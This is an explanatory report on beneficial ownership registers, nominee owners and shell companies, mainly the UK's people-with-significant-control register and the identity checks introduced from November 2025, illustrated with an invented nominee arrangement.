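# Beneficial ownership registers, nominees and shell companies, and whether a register could reveal an AI behind a company

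## What a beneficial ownership register records and what must be checked

A beneficial ownership register is an official record of the people who ultimately own or control companies. Ordinary company registers list directors and often shareholders, but a shareholder can be another company or a person holding the shares for somebody else, so the list may not show who makes the decisions and receives the profits. Governments want this information mainly to investigate money laundering, corruption, tax fraud and sanctions evasion. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global anti-money-laundering standards, cites in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) a 2011 World Bank and United Nations review of more than 150 large corruption cases. Most of the cases involved at least one company or similar vehicle that hid its real owner.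 Registers are also relevant to AI, because some proposals would let an AI system run a company as long as the papers name a human. How much that requirement would achieve depends partly on whether anyone can check what the named human actually does.

Tarn Street Holdings Ltd is an invented company with 100 shares, all in the name of Joan Pell, a retired bookkeeper and its only director. It has no staff and sells nothing. It owns one flat and has one bank account. Martin Reeve provided the money for the flat and pays Pell £1,000 a year for the use of her name. When they set up the company, Pell signed a promise to hold the shares for Reeve and vote them as he directs, and a power of attorney that lets him operate the bank account. She also gave him an undated letter of resignation. Reeve keeps all these papers in his desk.

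Pell is the legal owner because the shares are in her name. Reeve is the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, regardless of whose name is on its papers. Pell is also a nominee, a person who holds shares or a directorship in her own name but acts on someone else's instructions. Tarn Street is a shell company, a company with no significant business or staff of its own that people use to hold assets, move money or sign contracts. In an ordinary one-person business, the same person is both the legal owner and the beneficial owner, so the distinction isn't needed. Under FATF's definitions, only a human can be a beneficial owner, and holding shares as a nominee never makes someone a beneficial owner.

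Nothing in the arrangement is necessarily illegal so far. Banks and brokers routinely hold shares in their own names for clients. Proxies vote for shareholders who cannot attend a meeting, and large investors, governments and workforces appoint directors to represent them on boards. FATF lets countries exempt such nominees from its special rules if the risk of abuse is low and the authorities already have good information on the beneficial owner. Shell companies also have ordinary uses. A family may keep its wealth in one, or a business group may use one to hold shares in its subsidiaries. Reeve might not want his neighbours to know that he owns the flat.

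Pell's role becomes a problem if she tells a register or a bank that she is the beneficial owner. FATF uses the term "signature for sale" for the barest version of her role, in which the nominee only hides another person's name. It describes open marketing of this service as relatively common among formation agents, the businesses that set up companies for customers. It also describes the undated resignation letter, which lets the real owner dismiss a nominee at will, even retroactively. For this it draws on Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* (2022), a World Bank report on how nominees help hide the people who control shell companies. Many nominees have no contract. They are relatives, friends or employees of the real owner, or people short of money who sign for a fee and may later face threats if they want to stop.

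### How much ownership or control counts

The law must define how large a stake, or how much influence, makes someone a beneficial owner. Most systems start with a shareholding threshold. FATF caps this threshold at 25% and suggests lower ones where the risk is greater.

If five people each own 20% of a company and the threshold is 25%, none of them qualifies as a beneficial owner based on shares. A 20% threshold would include all five, but if a sixth equal partner joined, each would hold about 16.7% and again nobody would qualify. If no other test of control identifies anyone either, FATF's fallback is to record a senior manager, marked as a manager. This does not make the manager a beneficial owner, though a hurried reader of the register could easily think it does.

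Five shareholders in a company may each own their shares, or four of them may be friends holding shares for the fifth, who is then the true owner of 100%. Under the standard, shares held through nominees count towards the person behind them, and countries may add together the stakes of shareholders who act in concert. But these rules can be applied only if someone knows about the arrangement.

Multiplying stakes along a chain of companies can understate a person's control. If a person owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the target, multiplying gives 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%, just under the threshold. That is the person's share of the target's profits, but their voting power is greater, because owning 60% of the holding company normally lets them decide how it votes its entire 40% stake.

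A control test covers this case. The European Union's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024), part of its new anti-money-laundering regulation, counts people as beneficial owners if they control an entity with a direct ownership interest in the company. *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) of the same regulation defines such an interest as 25% or more. The holding company's 40% qualifies and the person controls the holding company, so the person is a beneficial owner despite the 24% figure.

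How a country calculates indirect ownership can determine whether its register shows anyone at all. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority which of three methods then in use was correct under the older EU rules, which set the threshold at more than 25%. One method multiplies the percentages held at each link in the ownership chain. Another, the "rolling" test, follows every link above 25% up to a human. The "dominance" test identifies whoever holds more than half of any entity that has more than 25% of the company. The Authority's website lists the question as still under review. According to Deloitte Legal, the accepted practice in Germany is to require more than 50% at each level of control, and multiplication is not allowed. The table applies the three methods to the example above, to a chain that the law firm described and to a weaker holding.

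| Stakes, from the person down to the company | Multiplication | Rolling test | Dominance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 24%: missed | Caught | Caught |
| 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 25%: missed | Caught | Missed |
| 30%, 40% | 12%: missed | Caught | Missed |

The law firm offered the four-link chain as a case in which real control is obvious but multiplying the stakes identifies nobody. This slightly overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because a holder of exactly half has no majority, so a strict dominance test identifies nobody either. The EU's newer wording, "25% or more", would catch this chain, but if one of the 50% stakes were 49%, the product would fall to 24.5%. The rolling test catches all of these cases, but it also lists people like the one in the last row, who has a 12% economic interest and perhaps little say.

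A person's share of the votes in a company can also differ from their share of the ownership. If a founder keeps 10 of 100 shares, and each of those carries 20 votes while the others carry one, the founder has 200 of the 290 votes, about 69%. FATF therefore tells countries to look at voting rights as well as shareholdings, and at the power to appoint most of the senior management (the right to name a single representative does not amount to control). A lender can have control through the terms of a loan, particularly one that converts into voting shares, although an ordinary bank loan rarely gives it. Some companies, such as British companies limited by guarantee, have no shares, and FATF reports that formation agents have marketed companies without shares as a way to defeat disclosure rules.

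The last kind of control is influence with no legal form, such as the hold that a parent, spouse or business associate may have over the person named in the company's papers. The UK, the EU and the United States word these tests differently, but all reach beyond shareholdings in some way. FATF says that informal control is harder to detect and will matter less when a register routinely collects data. Reeve has this informal kind of control. Tarn Street's public papers list no shares or office for him, and he qualifies as beneficial owner only because Pell does what he tells her.

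### Three things to check

Suppose Tarn Street's filing names Joan Pell as its beneficial owner. A registrar could check whether a person called Joan Pell exists, whether she is the person making the filing, and whether she really owns or controls the company.

The registrar can check that Pell exists by looking for her in a passport database, a tax file or the electoral roll. It can check that the filer is Pell, and not someone with a copy of her passport, by asking the filer to present the passport in person and comparing their face with the photograph. These two checks make up identity verification. Ownership verification, which FATF calls verification of "status", means checking that she owns or controls the company.

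Pell passes identity verification because she is a real person showing her own passport. The checks cannot separate a willing nominee from a genuine owner, because both are telling the truth about who they are. They still help by keeping out invented people and making stolen identities harder to use. They also give investigators a real person to question, such as Pell, who knows who pays her.

To verify ownership, FATF suggests asking whether the person holds enough shares, votes or control rights to meet the definition, and whether the answer fits the company's structure and risk profile. It also suggests asking whether the person exercises those rights in her own name or on the instructions of an undisclosed third party. Pell does well on the first question too. Her share certificate is real, the shareholder register lists her, and she signed the board minutes. Most documents a registrar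 would naturally request are evidence of legal ownership, and Pell is the legal owner. The power of attorney would reveal Reeve's role, but only if somebody gave it to the registrar.

Only the answer to the question about instructions would reveal the truth, and the company's paperwork will not provide it. Bank records might, by showing that Reeve paid for the flat and moves the money. An interview asking how a retired bookkeeper came to buy it might too. FATF expects such investigative checks to be done by law enforcement or, where the law requires a professional to form the company, by that professional. It also encourages countries to consider having banks report any mismatch between the register and their customer files. This helps when the bank knows more than the registrar, but if Pell told the bank the same story, there will be no mismatch to report.

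FATF accepts that when the legal owner, director and beneficial owner of a very small company are all the same person, a country may decide to verify only that person's identity. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, since a great many companies fit the description and most of them are presumably what they seem. Tarn Street also fits it, but only because Pell made a false declaration. If she had admitted to being a nominee, the company would have counted as higher risk and been checked more closely.

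*Verification of beneficial ownership data*, a guide from Open Ownership, an organisation that promotes ownership disclosure, says accidental errors are easier to deal with than deliberate falsehoods. Software can reject a misspelt country or shareholdings that add up to 130%. The guide also describes a filing as a statement about ownership at a certain time, not as an absolute truth. This caution is useful even with honest companies. If Pell owned Tarn Street outright when she filed in January, then agreed in March to hold the shares for Reeve, her entry would be out of date even though it was correct when she made it.

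### What the international standard asks

FATF's Recommendation 24 is the global standard on the ownership of companies. It dates from 2003, and FATF strengthened it in 2012 and again in March 2022. FATF reviewed its member countries against the earlier text and found that only 9% were effective at preventing the misuse of companies, the lowest score for any of the goals it assesses. Fewer than half had rules that largely complied with the Recommendation. Assessments against the 2022 text begin only with the following round of reviews.

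The revised Recommendation requires countries to draw on more than one source. Companies must find out who their beneficial owners are and keep the information. Each country must also either have a public body hold the information in a register or provide an alternative that gives the authorities rapid and efficient access to it. The alternative can draw on the records that banks and other regulated firms keep on their customers. Countries must consider the risks from foreign companies with sufficient links to them, as well as those formed under their own law. The information must be adequate to identify the owner, accurate and up to date, with one month as the indicative limit for recording a change. Public access remains optional. Matthew McGlynn notes in RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era* (October 2026), a commentary for a British defence think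 tank, that FATF has not moved towards requiring public registers.

"Accurate" now means that somebody has verified the information. In *FATF recommendation 24*, Open Ownership welcomed this requirement but found little detail on what adequate verification would be. The 2023 guidance adds some detail, including the distinction between identity and status, but it is not binding and lets each country decide how deep the checks go, based on its assessment of risk. It also states that verification does not mean zero failures. A country could plausibly claim to follow the standard while checking the ownership of very few companies.

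The standard is more specific about nominees. Countries must adopt at least one of three measures: disclosure, licensing or prohibition. Under a disclosure rule, Pell would have to tell the company that she is a nominee and name Reeve. The register would hold both facts, and the public record would mark her as a nominee, perhaps with an asterisk. Under a licensing rule, she would need a licence or membership of a regulated profession, and would have to keep records of the person she acts for. A country may instead prohibit nominees. FATF warns that removing them from the law is usually not enough, since informal nominees exist whether or not the law mentions them, so a prohibition needs real penalties and a way to detect nominees.

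These measures work well on nominees who are prepared to disclose their role, but the main worry is nominees who hide it. Pell can evade a disclosure rule, a licensing rule or a prohibition by saying that the company is hers. FATF acknowledges this problem and recommends relying more on punishment for false declarations where the arrangement is informal. This is reasonable, because prosecutors may be able to prove that a declaration was false even if they cannot trace the money behind the flat, and £1,000 a year is poor pay for risking a conviction. But the strength of the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught, and therefore on who checks the declarations and how.

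If Pell accepts the risk, the register will show her name, a holding of 100% and perhaps a note that she has verified her identity. The entry would be the same if she truly owned the company, so it does not prove that she does.

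## The UK register from 2016 to 2025: owners declared without checks

The United Kingdom was the first G20 country to open a central public register of beneficial owners, and for almost eight years it did very little checking of what companies declared before publishing it. Companies House, the agency that registers British companies, began collecting the declarations on 30 June 2016. UK law calls a registrable beneficial owner a person with significant control, or PSC. Anyone can download the whole register for free, so outsiders have been able to study its errors in bulk.

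### Whom a company had to name

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, which Parliament amended to create the register, a person who meets any one of five conditions is a PSC:

1. holding more than 25% of the shares, directly or indirectly;
2. holding more than 25% of the voting rights, directly or indirectly;
3. holding the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board;
4. having the right to exercise significant influence or control over the company, or exercising it in practice;
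5. having that kind of influence or control over a trust or partnership that would itself meet one of the other conditions.

The UK government explains "significant influence or control" in separate statutory guidance, the current version of which dates from March 2026.

For shares held through other companies, the Act uses a form of the dominance test. A person with a majority stake at every link in a chain of companies counts as holding all the shares held by the last company in the chain. A "majority stake" can also come from dominant influence or the power to appoint the board, so a holder of exactly half may still qualify. If two shareholders agree in advance how to vote together, each counts as holding both stakes.

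The Act follows the international standard on nominee shareholdings, so Tarn Street should name Martin Reeve and leave out Joan Pell. It treats voting and appointment rights the same way if their holder can use them only on someone else's instructions. The definition is hard to fault, but the Act relies on the company to apply it to itself.

The register sometimes names a company as an owner instead of a person. This is lawful if the named company meets one of the conditions and already discloses its own owners, either because it files with the UK register or because its shares trade on an approved stock exchange in Europe, the United States, Japan or Israel. The reader can then look up the next company in the chain. An unlisted foreign company does not qualify, so the British company has to name the human behind it.

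If nobody meets any of the conditions, the company files a statement that it has no registrable person. A company with five shareholders holding 20% each, for example, could properly file this statement. Jofre and Knobel (2025) point out in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* that the UK, unlike many countries, does not then require the company to name a senior manager, so the entry names no human. A company that is still trying to identify its owners can file a different statement. During this period, companies did not have to provide evidence for either statement.

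The public entry for a person gives a name, nationality, country of residence, contact address, month and year of birth, and the conditions the person meets. Shareholdings appear in bands, such as 25% to 50%. Companies House withholds home addresses and days of birth, and hides the whole entry in rare cases where the company's activities put someone at serious risk of violence. According to the business department's *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (BEIS, 2019), 72 people had obtained this full protection by the end of 2018.

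Since June 2017 companies have had 28 days to record a change and file it. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly files false information commits an offence that carries up to two years in prison. People who know that they control a company must tell the company even if it has not asked, and failing to do so can also be an offence.

### What Companies House could refuse

Until the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the law required Companies House to accept filings in good faith. BEIS's cost assessment for the planned reform, *Corporate Transparency and Companies House Register Reform* (2022), states that the registrar had no power to query information on registration and only limited powers to remove it later, even if it was fraudulent. The registrar could design forms that blocked impossible entries and pursue companies that filed nothing. But it could not refuse to register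 a company on the grounds that the named owner seemed unlikely, as the anti-corruption group Global Witness complained in its 2018 study *The companies we keep*. Money-laundering rules required formation agents to check their customers, but did not require the same of Companies House, which received about 40% of new companies directly. Companies House had six staff policing some four million companies until around the start of 2018, when it increased them to 20.

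Kevin Brewer formed companies in the names of British politicians without their knowledge, which showed that the registrar did not check filings. In March 2018 he became the first person prosecuted for a false company filing and was fined £12,000.

The number of companies with no current ownership information on file fell from 226,445 in July 2017 to 25,133 by January 2019, and BEIS put compliance above 99%. That calculation counts a company as compliant if it has filed something, so Tarn Street would have counted as compliant with Pell's name on the form.

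Enforcement also focused on failures to report. By March 2019 the courts had convicted 65 directors and 77 companies of failing to notify the registrar of their PSCs or of changes to them. Fines were typically £300 to £500. Prosecutions later declined. *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025), an analysis by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, shows none under the PSC rules in 2022 and four in the first quarter of 2023.

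### What analysts could see in the data

A filing can break the rules because the filer misunderstood them or because someone wants to stay hidden. The register shows many of the breaches, but it almost never shows which of these reasons explains them.

On the register alone, a company that had apparently made a mistake could look the same as a suspected shell company, because both could file a "no registrable person" statement. In 2017 a property company belonging to Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, filed one although he and his wife each held more than 25%. His spokesman blamed an accountant's mistake, and nobody alleged that it was intentional. In the same year three British companies filed much the same statement while the Ukrainian bank PrivatBank was alleging that its former owners had moved about $1.7 billion of its money through such companies. The former owners denied this.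 Reporters found no trace of the three companies at their London addresses. In early 2018 two of them changed their entries to name a man with an address in the Ukrainian city where the bank has its headquarters.

Both examples come from Global Witness, whose study remains the broadest published search for suspicious patterns in the register. Working with volunteer data scientists from the charity DataKind UK, Global Witness combined the entire register as of 1 March 2018 with data on company officers, politicians and disqualified directors, more than 10 million records in all. About 87% of companies had named at least one PSC, and most of those entries looked ordinary. The team searched the rest for four patterns.

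The largest group was the 335,010 companies, about 8% of the total, that declared no registrable person. Many of these declarations must be true. In a survey of 500 companies that BEIS commissioned, 8% also reported having no PSC, though a company that had lied to the registrar would presumably tell the interviewer the same thing. Clusters of these declarations at single addresses are better evidence that some were false. At addresses with more than 100 companies, an average of 3% declared no registrable person, but at one business centre in Leeds 95% of 1,157 companies did. A man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion directed 761 of them. It is very unlikely that so many companies at one address, most of them with the same director, all had five or more owners with similar stakes.

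The team also found 10,150 companies that named as their controller a foreign company from a country with no approved stock exchange, which the rules almost never allow. Nearly three-quarters of those foreign companies had links to a secrecy jurisdiction. The team found 328 companies in circles, where A names B as its controller and B names A, either directly or through other companies. UK law prohibits circular shareholdings, so these entries are wrong whatever the filer intended.

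The fourth pattern was meant to catch nominees. Just 31 people were each listed as a PSC of more than 100 companies, and together they accounted for over 9,000 companies. They were not necessarily all nominees. One ran a formation agency that sells "shelf companies", which are formed in advance and kept dormant until a customer buys them, and the agent may really own them until the sale. The search would also miss a nominee like Pell, who had only one company. When Jofre and Knobel analysed 5.2 million listed owners in 2025, 88% were linked to only one entity.

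The best evidence of honest error comes from early 2018, when Companies House wrote to more than 3,000 companies that had entered another company as their controller. BEIS reports that over 70% changed their records and 5% confirmed that the entry was right, while the registrar continued to pursue the remaining 25%. People hiding an owner could also have changed the entry, for instance by naming a nominee, but such a high rate of correction suggests that many companies had misread the rules.

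Seven years later the same mistake, or the same trick, was still common. In March 2025 Tax Policy Associates searched the data for foreign companies entered as PSCs, removed those it could identify as listed on a stock exchange, and counted 65,000. Transparency International UK, the British branch of the anti-corruption organisation, publicised that figure and is often given as its source. Within days Tax Policy Associates improved its filter and cut the count to about 50,000. That is about five times Global Witness's 2018 count, but the two are not directly comparable. Global Witness counted only foreign companies from countries without an approved exchange, so it left out private German companies, for example, which the later count includes. Tax Policy Associates' map also plots dissolved companies and entries that have since ended.

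Tax Policy Associates believes that the vast majority of the 50,000 break the law, and that seems right, since the rule is clear and its exceptions are narrow. The word "hiding" in the headline is harder to support because, according to the article itself, some of the entries are errors, and the official form allowed them without a warning. A company secretary commenting under a pseudonym described correcting mistakes of the same kind made by lawyers at large firms. The count is therefore a reasonable estimate of non-compliance, but how much of it is concealment is unknown.

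Graham Barrow, a financial crime specialist, told Parliament's Business and Trade Committee in February 2024 that 330,000 of the 667,000 companies registered in 2018 never made another filing (*Implementation of Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, 2024). He accepted that many would have been failed businesses, but doubted that failures approached half of all registrations. His figure doesn't show whether the declared owners were real, because companies formed for an abandoned business idea, to reserve a name or for a single fraud could all stop filing. It does show how little time a checker may have. Barrow described companies that open a bank account, empty an £8,000 overdraft and are finished within 24 hours, so a correction even a few days later is useless. He also estimated that at least 10,000 to 12,000 people a year receive letters about companies formed with their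 stolen names or addresses. Their complaints reveal deliberate deception that the bulk data cannot, because the victims know the entries are false.

None of the methods can detect a willing nominee with a plausible story. The counts of suspicious entries leave out such cases but include a great many mistakes, so actual concealment could be higher or lower than they suggest.

### Scottish limited partnerships

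The closest thing to an experiment on the register came in 2017, when the government extended disclosure to Scottish limited partnerships but not to similar partnerships. A limited partnership has at least one partner who runs it and at least one who mainly contributes money. In Scotland, unlike the rest of the UK, it is a legal entity separate from its partners, so it can own property and open a bank account in its own name. It need not file accounts if one of its partners is a limited company. Investment funds had long used the form before others took it up. Transparency International UK's *Offshore in the UK* found that 5,215 were registered in 2016 alone, more than in the first hundred years after Parliament created them in 1907. Over 100 had featured in the Global Laundromat, a vast money-laundering scheme.

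EU rules required legal entities to disclose their owners, so the UK government applied the requirement to Scottish partnerships, which are legal entities, but not to English, Welsh or Northern Irish ones. The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper that had campaigned on the issue, counted 116 new Scottish partnerships in the week of the announcement in June 2017 and seven in the week in July when the rule began to take effect. English registrations rose from 13 to 64 between the same two weeks, which would offset nearly half of the fall. The Scottish decline lasted, according to annual figures that ministers gave MPs and the website Parallel Parliament republished.

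| Year | New Scottish limited partnerships | New Northern Irish limited partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 5,706 | not given |
| 2016/17 | 4,932 | 73 |
| 2017/18 | 2,689 | 349 |
| 2018/19 | 751 | 63 |
| 2019/20 | 657 | 40 |
| 2020/21 | 591 | 32 |

Registrations in 2020/21 were about 90% below the 2015/16 level. They had already slipped before the rule, perhaps because of the bad publicity, but they collapsed too suddenly in the summer of 2017 for the publicity to be the main cause.

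The Northern Irish column shows a surge in the year of the reform. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister told MPs that the Scottish rule should not have had any significant effect on demand there, because Northern Irish partnerships have no legal personality. This makes legal sense, but many buyers evidently did not need legal personality. openDemocracy, a news website, found agents in the former Soviet Union advertising the Northern Irish form as free of tax, accounts and named owners. Still, the surge was brief and amounted to 276 extra partnerships in a year when Scotland lost 2,243. England took more, with a rise that The Herald later put at 142%. openDemocracy also cites an Irish Times finding that misuse of limited partnerships in the Republic of Ireland began only after the Scottish reform.

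Some filings connect the two forms directly, although registration counts cannot prove that the same customers moved from one to the other. The Herald found at least 228 Scottish partnerships that named an English or Northern Irish partnership as their controller, which left the owner anonymous. The newspaper also traced 489 of the 634 Scottish partnerships formed in the first six months of the new rule to mail-forwarding addresses, and the controllers they named were barely identifiable people or opaque companies. Many older partnerships did not comply at all. In March 2018, 35% of those on the register told Companies House that they had not finished looking for their owners, even though each could be fined £500 a day. In 2024 Barrow told MPs that other limited partnerships had almost taken over from the Scottish ones, and that some were being used to evade sanctions.

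The episode supports an unchecked register more than its critics usually allow. If users of Scottish partnerships had seen no risk in a false declaration, they could have invented an owner and stayed. Most of the demand disappeared instead, so even an unverified form, backed by a criminal penalty, must have deterred some of them. It is unknown how much of the underlying crime also stopped. Some users switched to a similar entity in a neighbouring jurisdiction that didn't require the form, and others may have moved to countries where nobody was counting.

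### The case for an open register without checks

One argument for the old system is that forming a company cost only £12 and usually took less than a day. In its final assessment of the 2023 Act, DBT (2024), which replaced BEIS as the business department, estimates that incorporation is worth about £9.6 billion a year to the owners of companies with fewer than ten employees. About £7.7 billion of this comes from limited liability, which protects owners from the company's debts.

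But that is the value of having a company, and a founder who has to show a passport still gets one. The same assessment puts the cost of the entire reform to business at £18.9 million a year, including about £10 of each person's time for an identity check. It also values the register's data at £1 billion to £3 billion a year to its users, so making the data 5% more useful would be worth at least £50 million, well above the cost to business. These are rough official estimates, and Companies House bears further costs, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for cheap incorporation to be a good argument against basic checks.

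The better argument for a free public register is that outsiders check the data without being paid. After Companies House removed its charges in 2015, searches of company data rose from about 6 million a year to over 2 billion. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* recounts that in November 2016 a group of outsiders found 2,160 owners whose stated year of birth was 2016, and others with years as late as 9988. Companies House responded by adding a prompt for anyone apparently under 16 or over 100. It also began looking for circular ownership after Global Witness had found it. Police officers told BEIS's researchers that the register made company networks quicker to investigate, and Barrow called its opening in 2016 pivotal because it exposed decades of abuse.

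Making the register public may also have made some nominees reluctant to be listed as owners. Global Witness found over 800 people who were directors of more than 100 companies, compared with 31 who were listed as owners of that many. Nominee directors seem to have been much easier to arrange than nominee owners, though the gap could also mean that each nominee owner was listed for fewer companies.

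But the inspectors had no power to correct anything. In 2015 Global Witness exposed a group of British companies that held London property worth £147 million and had possible links to a former Kazakh secret police chief. When it looked again in May 2018, three of the four companies, by then under new ownership, declared that they had no registrable person, and Companies House had accepted this. The birth-date prompt did not block implausible entries either. In a 2019 follow-up study, Global Witness found companies at one London address whose declared controllers were under two years old.

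BEIS recorded about 480,000 views of PSC pages a month but an average of only ten ownership queries. The department's 2022 assessment described reports of inaccurate data as extremely low for the size of the register. The low number of reports is poor evidence of accuracy, because most readers cannot tell when an owner is false. Banks, which have other information, were divided in BEIS's interviews, and some said they relied on better sources. An open register works well against entries that are absurd, that contradict one another or whose victims complain, but it is weak against consistent lies, which are the kind a careful criminal would file.

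Companies House gained the power to query and reject filings in March 2024, and to share suspicious information with the police. According to Transparency International UK, the fee for forming a company rose from £12 to £50 to help pay for this work. Compulsory identity checks followed in November 2025. The power to reject matters most for people whom British courts cannot easily reach, because the registrar can refuse their filings without finding them. Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely to show signs of fraud* (2025) counts 900,000 companies whose directors all live abroad and describes such directors as untouchable in practice.

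The new powers alone did not clean up the old entries. The count of 50,000 dates from a year after the powers came into force. Two months later, Jofre and Knobel reported a company with 41 registered owners, each claiming between 25% and 50% of the votes, for a total of more than 1,000%. The entry was still on the public register when Jofre and Knobel checked it by hand.

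## The UK identity checks that began in November 2025

On 18 November 2025 Companies House began requiring the directors and beneficial owners of British companies to prove who they are. Existing companies had a year to comply, and more than seven million people must do so. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives the aims as tackling fraud, improving the register's accuracy and making it harder for criminals to run companies with fake or stolen identities. The company with 41 registered owners could pass these checks, since its owners may all be real people.

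### Who must verify, and when

Each person must pass an identity check to receive a personal code, then give the code to Companies House with a statement that their identity is verified. The deadline depends on their role and, for many existing companies, on the annual confirmation statement, the filing in which a company confirms that its entry on the register is up to date.

| Role | When the person must verify |
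|---|---|
| Director of a new company | Before the company can register |
| New director of an existing company | Before appointment |
| New PSC | Within 14 days of the company's formation or of joining the register |
| Existing director | With the confirmation statement due between 18 November 2025 and 17 November 2026 |
| Existing PSC who is also a director of the company | In the 14 days after the company's confirmation statement date |
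| Existing PSC who is not a director of the company | In the first 14 days of their birth month |

Joan Pell, the paid nominee at the invented company Tarn Street, has to give her code twice because she is its director and falsely claims to be its owner. If the company's statement date is 10 March 2026, she gives the code as director in the statement and as owner between 11 and 24 March.

Directors of new companies must verify their identity earlier than owners, who have until 14 days after the company is formed. The one-day frauds that Graham Barrow described to MPs could be over before the owner's deadline. The earlier check on directors closes this gap only if the director is also the owner.

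Companies that declare no registrable person have no owner to check. If a company names another company as its owner, Companies House will not check the second company's officers until a later date. Tax Policy Associates counted roughly 50,000 entries in 2025 that name a foreign company as the owner. Nobody in those entries has to verify their identity as a PSC, though the British companies' directors must still verify theirs. Checks on companies that serve as directors will also come later.

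### Proving identity online, at a Post Office or through an agent

The free route is GOV.UK One Login, the government's online sign-in service. It accepts a biometric passport from any country, a UK photocard driving licence or one of several UK immigration documents. According to Companies House, some UK residents without these can instead use their bank details, National Insurance number and answers to security questions. Others can go to a Post Office. *How to prove your identity for Companies House at the Post Office* explains that staff photograph the applicant and scan their photo ID, and that the result usually arrives within a day.

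People can instead pay an Authorised Corporate Service Provider (ACSP), a firm permitted to verify its clients' identities for the register. ACSPs include accountants, solicitors and formation agents, and each must have a UK anti-money-laundering supervisor. The ACSP first collects the client's name, date of birth, email address and home addresses for the past 12 months. It can then use software to validate the security features of one photographic document, such as the data on a passport's chip. If a member of staff examines the documents by eye instead, the client must produce two, such as a passport and a utility bill, and the staff member must be trained to spot forgeries.

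The ACSP also compares the client's face with the photograph, in person or remotely. To catch invented identities, Companies House advises the ACSP to look for signs of an ordinary life, such as recent bank transactions or council tax bills sent to the home address. The ACSP may use a commercial verification platform for all these checks, but it remains responsible for the conclusion.

The ACSP sends Companies House the client's details and document numbers, but not copies of the documents. It declares that it is satisfied the client is who they claim to be, and keeps its evidence for seven years. Companies House can inspect this evidence at random, and it publishes a list of ACSPs it has suspended or removed (Companies House, 2025). The public register shows which ACSP made each check, when, and who supervises that ACSP.

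Both routes perform identity verification, and neither includes ownership verification. Nobody asks Pell whose money bought Tarn Street's flat.

An ACSP may know more than its identity statement contains. Companies House treats these identity checks as separate from the customer checks that money-laundering law requires. Pell's identity statement covers only his details and documents, so if his accountant learned from the customer checks that Martin Reeve had paid for the flat, the accountant would have to report it another way.

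### One code for every role

The personal code has 11 characters and belongs to the person rather than a company, so someone with ten directorships verifies once and uses the same code for each. The details attached to the code must match those on the register, so anyone whose date of birth is wrong there has to correct it before using the code.

The identity checks improve on the old register, where the same person could appear under several spellings and dates of birth. An investigator who finds one suspicious company can now look for others with the same verified director, and Companies House can search for people with an implausible number of roles.

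But people may share the code with anyone who files for them. Companies House allows this because many companies leave their filings to an accountant. Pell can therefore pass her identity check once and give the code to Reeve, who can then deal with Companies House as if he were her assistant.

A later rule should make that harder by requiring anyone who files a document to have a verified identity. *Delayed*, a briefing by the law firm Knights, explains that only a company's verified officers or employees, or an outside agent registered as an ACSP, will be able to file on its behalf. Reeve is not an officer or employee of Tarn Street, so he would have to hire an ACSP, give himself a job there or have Pell submit the filings. The first two options would connect someone other than Pell to the filings.

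The government first planned this rule for spring 2026, then for November 2026. *Companies House* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports a further delay to November 2027 at the earliest. Until then, people who submit documents for a company do not have to verify their identity, though the people behind the company do.

### Results after one year

Around 90% of live companies had complied by the end of the first year, and Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). More precisely, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement on 11 November 2026, and another 11.4% were on a path towards compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*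 (2026).

The 12.18 million figure counts appointments, so a person with several roles is counted several times. The compliance figure may also measure compliance by directors better than by owners, because a director's code goes into the confirmation statement, while an owner who is not a director has a separate deadline based on their birthday.

The process led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, or about one for every 160 verified appointments. Companies House also identified 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. These corrections make it easier to find people and to connect their companies. Fixing a mistyped birthday would count as a correction, so the total is not a count of false owners.

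Verification should at least remove the more absurd entries. *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader on a register that users searched 16 billion times in 2025.

A company with an invented director who cannot pass the check has to stop filing or replace the director with a real person. For *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, the technology company Shareflo searched more than three million active private companies for those that had stopped. It looked for companies that were materially overdue with their confirmation statements on 1 September 2026 but had not been similarly late a year earlier, and found 52,397 with at least one human director. By 19 September, 13,401 of these had filed. Of the 38,996 still overdue,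 5,321 had directors who had all verified elsewhere. The other 33,675 had at least one director who showed no sign of having verified.

Shareflo suggests that many of these directors cannot prove their identity. Some probably can't, because the increase was concentrated among companies more than a month late, while shorter delays rose only modestly. But the record would look the same if the business had failed during the year or the director had ignored the letters. About a quarter of the original group filed within three weeks, so many of the companies may just have been slow.

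The first people the Insolvency Service prosecuted for these offences had also been slow to comply. On 16 September 2026 the agency, which investigates misconduct by company directors, obtained convictions against three directors of two companies. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that one woman had taken part in board decisions and signed accounts while unverified. She completed the check about nine months late, shortly before her court date, and was fined £166. Her fellow director had verified his own identity but had not stopped her from acting, and was fined £307. The third director, at a clothing company, had also signed accounts before verifying and was fined £80. With costs and surcharges, each paid between £197 and £515. The court also convicted all three over late confirmation statements.

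None of these cases involved an invented person or a hidden owner. They may still persuade other directors to verify their identities, which is a reasonable purpose for early prosecutions, but the sums are too small to deter anyone running a profitable fraud. Companies House reserves its strongest powers for serious cases, such as those involving forged identity documents or evidence of other crimes. It is also likely to treat three or more offences in five years as serious.

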